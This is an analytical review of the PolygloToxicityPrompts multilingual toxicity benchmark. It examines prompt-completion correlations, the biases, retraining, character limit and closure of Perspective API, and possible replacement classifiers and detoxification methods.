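Much of a model's toxicity on PTP depends on the prompt. Across all models, the correlation between prompt toxicity and completion toxicity is 0.49, but tuned models match the prompt's toxicity less closely than base models do, especially when the prompt is highly toxic.

| Correlation with prompt toxicity | All prompts | Low-toxicity prompts | High-toxicity prompts |
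|---|---|---|---|
| Base models | 0.65 | not reported | not reported |
| Preference-tuned models | 0.49 | 0.43 | 0.16 |
| Instruction-tuned models | 0.44 | 0.32 | 0.18 |

For base models, prompt toxicity accounts for about 42% of the variation in completion toxicity (a correlation of 0.65, squared). We would expect this from imitation, since abusive text usually stays abusive. Tuned models still match the tone of mild prompts to some extent, but they match the tone of toxic prompts much less consistently. Narrowing the range of prompts lowers a correlation by itself, but that should affect mild and toxic prompts about equally, so it probably doesn't explain the gap between them.

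Jain and colleagues interpret the weak correlation for toxic prompts as a sign of better safeguards. That is probably right for tuned models as a group, since their average toxicity is also lower. But a weak correlation isn't enough by itself to show better safeguards, because a model that answered every toxic prompt with equally toxic text would have a correlation of zero.

The Dutch model GEITje-7B has the lowest correlation between prompt and completion toxicity of any family, at 0.04, and Jain and colleagues list it among the better-safeguarded models. That classification calls for caution, because GEITje-7B is a base model and its completions scored nearly the same whatever the prompt, averaging 0.132 with a standard deviation of only 0.03. It seems more likely that something went wrong with its completions than that it had learned to resist toxic prompts.

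Despite the correlations, completions covered the whole range of toxicity at every level of prompt toxicity, so some harmless prompts led to toxic completions and some toxic prompts led to harmless ones. Filtering out toxic prompts would therefore reduce toxic output but not eliminate it.

### Comparison with RTP-LX and WildChat

Jain and colleagues ran the multilingual models on two other sets of prompts, and PTP produced higher average toxicity than either.

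*RTP-LX* starts with 1,000 English prompts from RealToxicityPrompts. Half are openly toxic, and half are milder but have toxic endings in the original text. Professional translators adapted them into other languages, replacing American references where they could. George Washington, for example, became Toussaint Louverture in Haitian French. For most languages, native speakers also wrote 50 to 100 prompts that contain no profanity, are hard to translate into English and could lead to something offensive in their culture. In Thailand, where the monarchy is a very sensitive subject, a question about what a monarch does could qualify.

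The other set came from WildChat's conversations with ChatGPT. Because these are mostly in English, Jain and colleagues machine-translated user messages and sampled them across the four toxicity bands. They used whole messages instead of cutting them in half.

Models produce more toxic text from PTP than from RTP-LX, which PolygloToxicityPrompts attributes to PTP's longer prompts. For WildChat, it suggests that preference tuning protects models better against what users type than against toxic text from the web. Both explanations are reasonable, but the comparison can't show that PTP's prompts are more effective because they occur naturally. Real people also wrote WildChat's messages and RTP-LX's English prompts, and the three sets differ in length, topic, amount of translation and mix of toxicity.

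Duan and colleagues' results also suggest that translation isn't the main reason. They tested the same models on difficult prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, which, like the PTP prompts they used, are untranslated English. Untuned Llama 3.1 scored 0.427 on these and 0.643 on PTP, and the other three models in the table above also scored higher on PTP. Length could be the reason, though RealToxicityPrompts and PTP also selected their prompts differently. Shortening PTP's prompts to the length of RTP-LX's, and matching those two sets for toxicity, would be a fairly easy way to find out.

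RTP-LX may also contain kinds of harm that PTP misses. A list of common toxic words flagged only about 24% of RTP-LX's toxic prompts, and an even smaller share of those that native speakers wrote. *RTP-LX* criticises PTP's automated pipeline for lacking the cultural sensitivity that speakers of each language bring. A prompt set can therefore produce lower toxicity scores and still be better at finding subtle, local forms of offence, particularly if the scoring tool doesn't recognise them.

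### Continuing a page or answering a user

PTP's prompts are also unusual input for a chatbot. Jain and colleagues put each prompt into the format the model's developer required, but added no instruction to continue the text. A chat model therefore received half a web page, often cut off mid-word, as a user message. It might continue the page, but it might also comment on it, refuse, or ask what the user wants.

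Some tuned models did continue the prompt. Given a diary entry full of swearing about a terrible day, the 70-billion-parameter Tulu 2-DPO continued it in the same voice, and Perspective scored the result 0.93. But if Llama 2-Chat often refused or changed the subject, that would easily explain its EP of less than 1%.

Some of the reduction in toxicity after tuning probably comes from models no longer continuing the text at all, which complicates the comparison with base models. A base model that writes a clean ending to an abusive page and a chat model that asks the user to clarify will both get a low toxicity score, though only the base model has continued the text. Counting how many of the tuned models' completions are real continuations, and scoring those separately, would give a better idea of how much of the reduction comes from this change.

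## The scoring tool, its errors and its closure

The PTP team used Perspective API both to select prompts and to score the models' continuations, so its errors affect both steps. Jigsaw, which runs Perspective, also partly funded the research. In *PolygloToxicityPrompts*, Jain and colleagues acknowledged several of the tool's problems, including its tendency to overrate the toxicity of German text and its unannounced retraining.

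Using Perspective to score both prompts and completions can make completions seem to follow their prompts more closely than they do. Hartmann and colleagues list kinds of harmless text that Perspective tends to score as toxic, such as African-American English and writing by or about gay people. In Jigsaw's own early tests, the sentence "I am a gay man" scored as toxic. If a page like this is placed in a high toxicity band, a polite continuation on the same subject will probably score high too. This raises the measured correlation between prompt and completion toxicity, although neither text is toxic. Perspective also often misses veiled hate speech, so pages containing it can end up in the lower bands, and completions that repeat it can get low scores.

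Some developers, including Google and DeepMind, have also used Perspective to remove toxic pages from training data. A model trained on the remaining pages, which have low Perspective scores, should do better on PTP whether or not people would find its writing less offensive.

### Unequal treatment of languages

Nogara and colleagues (2025) found that Perspective rates German text as more toxic than comparable text in other languages. Ghosh and colleagues (2021) found that an abusive Hindi word scored 0.10, while the same insult in English scored 0.97. Hartmann and colleagues cite both results as evidence of bias between languages.

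The effect on PTP's language ranking is hard to work out, because a bias also changes which documents go into each band. Suppose Perspective adds 0.10 to the score of every German text. German documents in a given band are then really 0.10 milder than documents with the same scores in an unbiased language. If completions carry over 60% of a difference in prompt toxicity, the German completions will be 0.06 milder. Perspective adds 0.10 to these as well, so the German average comes out 0.04 too high. In general, for a bias b and a carry-over c:

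error in average toxicity = b × (1 − c)

The less closely a model follows the tone of its prompts, the more of any bias in the scoring tool appears in its scores, from none if it copies the tone perfectly to all of it if it ignores the prompts. PTP's language ranking comes from tuned models, which tend to follow prompts less closely than base models do, so much of any bias probably remains in the ranking.

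An error of 0.04 could easily change German's place in the ranking. It would affect the comparison of resource levels much less, because German is one of seven high-resource languages and the error would raise their average by less than 0.006. That increase would make the reported gap between high- and low-resource languages slightly too small, so this bias can't have created the gap.

If Perspective misses Hindi insults, it scores Hindi completions too low, which can't explain why Hindi ranks among the most toxic languages. The evidence is a single word from 2021, a year before Lees and colleagues described the multilingual model behind the service, and the newer model may well handle it better. Correcting the ranking would require an estimate of the bias in each of the 17 languages, ideally from texts that native speakers judge equally offensive.

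### Retraining without notice

Jigsaw retrained Perspective without providing version numbers that researchers could cite. It announced changes only in a discussion group and said it could not announce every update there.

Hartmann and colleagues report that rescoring RealToxicityPrompts with a later version of the tool moved about 10,000 prompts from toxic to non-toxic and only 232 the other way, reducing the number of toxic prompts by 49%. Rescoring also changed the ranking of 37 models on the toxicity test in HELM, a collection of language-model benchmarks.

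Nearly all the prompts that changed category became non-toxic, so a model scored with the older version would tend to look more toxic than an equally toxic model scored later. Someone comparing a new model with an old published score could mistake the difference for an improvement in safety.

PTP's comparisons among the 62 models it tested are safer, provided the team scored all the completions within a short period. The toxicity bands also depend on the version of Perspective in use when the team sorted the documents. If Perspective has become more lenient since then, fewer than half of the documents would now score 0.5 or more.

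### How much of each text Perspective scored

The evidence that Perspective scored only the first 501 characters of a text comes from *Hacker's Paradise* (Talas and Hutchings, 2023), a study of song lyrics posted to a cybercrime forum. One post full of swearing scored only 0.18 with a few mild comments before the lyrics, and 0.63 without them.

The two researchers then put harmless filler of different lengths in front of each post in a sample of 120. Once the filler was longer than 500 characters, every post got the same score. Even with 501 blank spaces as filler, every post scored 0.14.

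This is convincing evidence of a limit for English text in 2023. Users were unlikely to notice it, because the documentation allowed texts of up to 20 kilobytes and the tool's responses indicated that the score applied to the whole text. Talas and Hutchings reported the bug to the Perspective team. They mention no fix, and neither do Hartmann and colleagues, who repeat the finding but describe no test of their own. The limit therefore probably applied when the PTP team scored its texts.

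If Perspective scored only the start of each text, it left much of PTP unscored. An English prompt of 400 tokens has roughly 1,600 characters, so the tool would have scored less than a third of it. The whole document is about twice as long, so the tool would have scored about a sixth of it, all within the half that became the prompt. Abuse later in a long document therefore could not have put an innocuous prompt in the top band.

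The 501-character limit would have affected some models more than others. The smallest Bloomz model and Aya101 wrote short completions, most of which probably fit within it. GPT-3.5-Turbo's completions averaged slightly more than 501 characters, so Perspective probably didn't score the ends of many of them. If a base model wrote 512 tokens of English, or about 2,000 characters, Perspective would have scored only the first quarter. The limit would at least have made the comparison of long completions fairer, since text after the first 501 characters couldn't make any of them score as toxic.

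The limit might also differ between languages. An English character normally takes up one byte, so the lyrics tests don't show whether the limit is on characters or bytes. Perspective's model processes text as bytes, and most Hindi characters take up three. If the limit is on bytes, Perspective scored only about 170 characters of each Hindi text.

PTP's published data can be used to check this. Each record has separate scores for the document and the prompt. When a document is longer than about 1,000 characters, it and its prompt share the same first 501 characters. If Perspective scored only those characters, the two scores should be identical, or nearly so if Jigsaw retrained the model between the two requests. If the scores regularly differ by much, Perspective was scoring more than the opening.

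### Toxicity and safety

Perspective's definition of toxicity also differs from what many people would expect a safety test to measure. Jain and colleagues compared its scores with those of Llama Guard, the safety classifier they had used to sort the English prompts by topic. The correlation in English was 0.78, so one tool's scores account for about 61% of the variation in the other's.

The remaining disagreement is partly due to the tools' different purposes. Perspective can give a high score to swearing that harms nobody, while Llama Guard can flag unsafe content in polite language. In one example from Ai2's announcement of *PolygloToxicityPrompts*, Llama Guard identified a web address as inappropriate without seeing the page. The team concluded that toxicity and safety are related but distinct, and that each needs its own solutions.

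Most of the English prompts that Llama Guard classified as unsafe were sexually explicit, and both tools can probably detect such text easily. The correlation between the tools could be much lower for other kinds of text, such as threats or veiled racism.

Perspective's scores are also hard to interpret as probabilities. According to Hartmann and colleagues, Jigsaw adjusted them using a collection in which half of the texts were toxic. Even if the scores are accurate for that collection, a score of 0.9 means 9 to 1 odds that a text is toxic only when toxic and non-toxic texts are equally common. If just 1% of a chatbot's completions are toxic, a completion with that score has odds of 9 to 99, or about an 8% chance, of being toxic. EP, with its threshold of 0.5, may therefore greatly exaggerate how often the safest models write something toxic.

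### The closure and the score archive

Jigsaw will close Perspective on 31 December 2026. Jigsaw says AI has advanced and there is less demand for a separate tool of this kind. It stopped accepting new access requests in February 2026 and offers users no direct help in moving to a replacement. After the closure, nobody will be able to score new completions on PTP's original scale unless Jigsaw releases the model, as Hartmann and colleagues have asked it to do.

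They have also archived Perspective scores for 77 public datasets, which they collected between 22 May and 28 August 2026. The archive includes 847,420 records from PTP. That is just under twice PTP's 425,000 prompts, so the records are probably the prompts and their original continuations. The archive's figure for RealToxicityPrompts is also about twice that dataset's number of prompts. The archive contains scores for toxicity and five related attributes, such as insult and threat, but not the texts themselves, which users must get from the original datasets.

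The archive allows PTP's 2024 scores to be compared with 2026 scores for the same texts, which would show how much the scoring has changed and whether it changed equally in every language. Hartmann and colleagues left such an analysis to later work, and no one appears to have published one for PTP. Because Perspective doesn't reveal its version, Hartmann's team recorded the date of each request, and a change during those three months could be hard to identify.

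Saved scores can't be used to grade a new model, because the archive won't contain its completions. Researchers could train a substitute to imitate Perspective's scores on the archived texts, but it would also learn Perspective's errors, and nobody could check its scores on new kinds of text against Perspective's.

### Possible replacements

The closest replacement from PTP's research group, ToxicityPrompts, is *PolyGuard*, a family of safety classifiers released in 2025. It covers 17 languages, and its smallest version has 0.5 billion parameters, so it takes little compute to run. But it classifies text by safety rather than toxicity, so it could label a rude but harmless completion safe and a polite but dangerous one unsafe.

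Safety classifiers also sometimes disagree with each other. Krasnodębska and colleagues used PolyGuard and Llama Guard 3 to judge answers to prompts in eight of PTP's languages, with OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini deciding when they disagreed. The three models gave identical labels to more than 90% of the team's own harmful requests, but those requests were written to be unsafe, so even a tool that labelled everything unsafe would have agreed with the others most of the time. The team still found noticeable differences between PolyGuard and Llama Guard 3.

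Open toxicity classifiers are closer in purpose to Perspective, but they cover fewer of PTP's languages. Detoxify, the most widely used, covers seven languages, six of them in PTP. Its makers trained it on data from Jigsaw's public competitions and warn that it scores profanity as toxic regardless of the writer's tone or intent. Textdetox, which produced *Multilingual Text Detoxification with Parallel Data*, offers another open classifier. It covers 14 languages, including ten of PTP's, but not Czech, Dutch or Indonesian, which matter most to PTP's comparisons between languages.

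OmniTOX, a classifier described in *Omnilingual MT* (2026), a paper on machine translation for 1,600 languages, covers many more languages. Its average ROC AUC is 0.86, compared with 0.80 for an earlier classifier called MuTox. ROC AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen toxic text scores higher than a randomly chosen non-toxic one, so guessing gives 0.5, and OmniTOX ranks about one such pair in seven in the wrong order. A version trained only on English and Spanish still reached 0.82 across 30 languages, which is encouraging for languages with no labelled data. OmniTOX defines toxicity as profanity or language that may incite hate, violence or abuse, which is close to Perspective's definition but not identical.

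General-purpose language models can also judge toxicity. RTP-LX found that models agreed poorly with people on the overall toxicity of a text. Dan and colleagues report two further problems in recent work, poorly calibrated scores and judgements that don't fit local norms. The models RTP-LX tested are now old, and current ones may do considerably better, but that needs checking against native speakers' judgements in each language. A commercial model can also change without notice, which would bring back the retraining problem.

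None of these tools can extend the 2024 results. A more practical approach would be to download some of the old models again, run them and newer models on the same prompts, and score all the outputs with one fixed version of an open classifier. Native speakers could check a sample in each language. The new scores would replace the 2024 ones and allow a sound comparison between old and new models.

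### How researchers use PTP now

Recent studies already use PTP's prompts with other scoring tools. Duan and colleagues used Detoxify in a study that mainly tested GLOSS, their method for reducing toxicity without retraining the model.

GLOSS compares a model's internal activity on 500 pairs of toxic and non-toxic sentences and finds directions in that activity that distinguish them. It keeps the directions that most strongly favour words on a list of bad words, then removes them from the model's weights:

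W_new = (I − P) × W_old

Here W is a table of weights, I is the identity matrix (which leaves W unchanged), and P picks out the part of W that lies along the toxic directions. The study compared GLOSS with several other methods, including self-examination, in which a model checks its own answer for harm.

| Detoxify score on PTP prompts | Original model | Self-examination | GLOSS |
|---|---|---|---|
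| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 0.643 | 0.175 | 0.161 |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | 0.614 | 0.142 | 0.134 |
| Qwen3, 14 billion | 0.552 | 0.225 | 0.242 |
| Gemma 2, 9 billion | 0.459 | 0.285 | 0.215 |

GLOSS cut toxicity scores by more than half in all four models. Self-examination cut them almost as much in three of the models and slightly more in the fourth. Self-examination also barely changed the models' ability to predict ordinary text, while GLOSS somewhat reduced it.

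These results have their own circularity, because GLOSS uses a list of bad words to decide what to remove and Detoxify also penalises profanity. Some of the improvement may therefore come only from the models swearing less. Human ratings, or a classifier that better detects veiled insults, would help to show how much hostility GLOSS removes.

Researchers therefore now use PTP mainly as a source of difficult prompts, and each team scores the responses in its own way. The PTP leaderboard appears to be unmaintained, and none of the leading models of late 2026 seems to have a published score. Researchers who still have access to Perspective could test one of these models before the end of December, but retraining of Perspective since 2024 would make any comparison with the original 62 models approximate.
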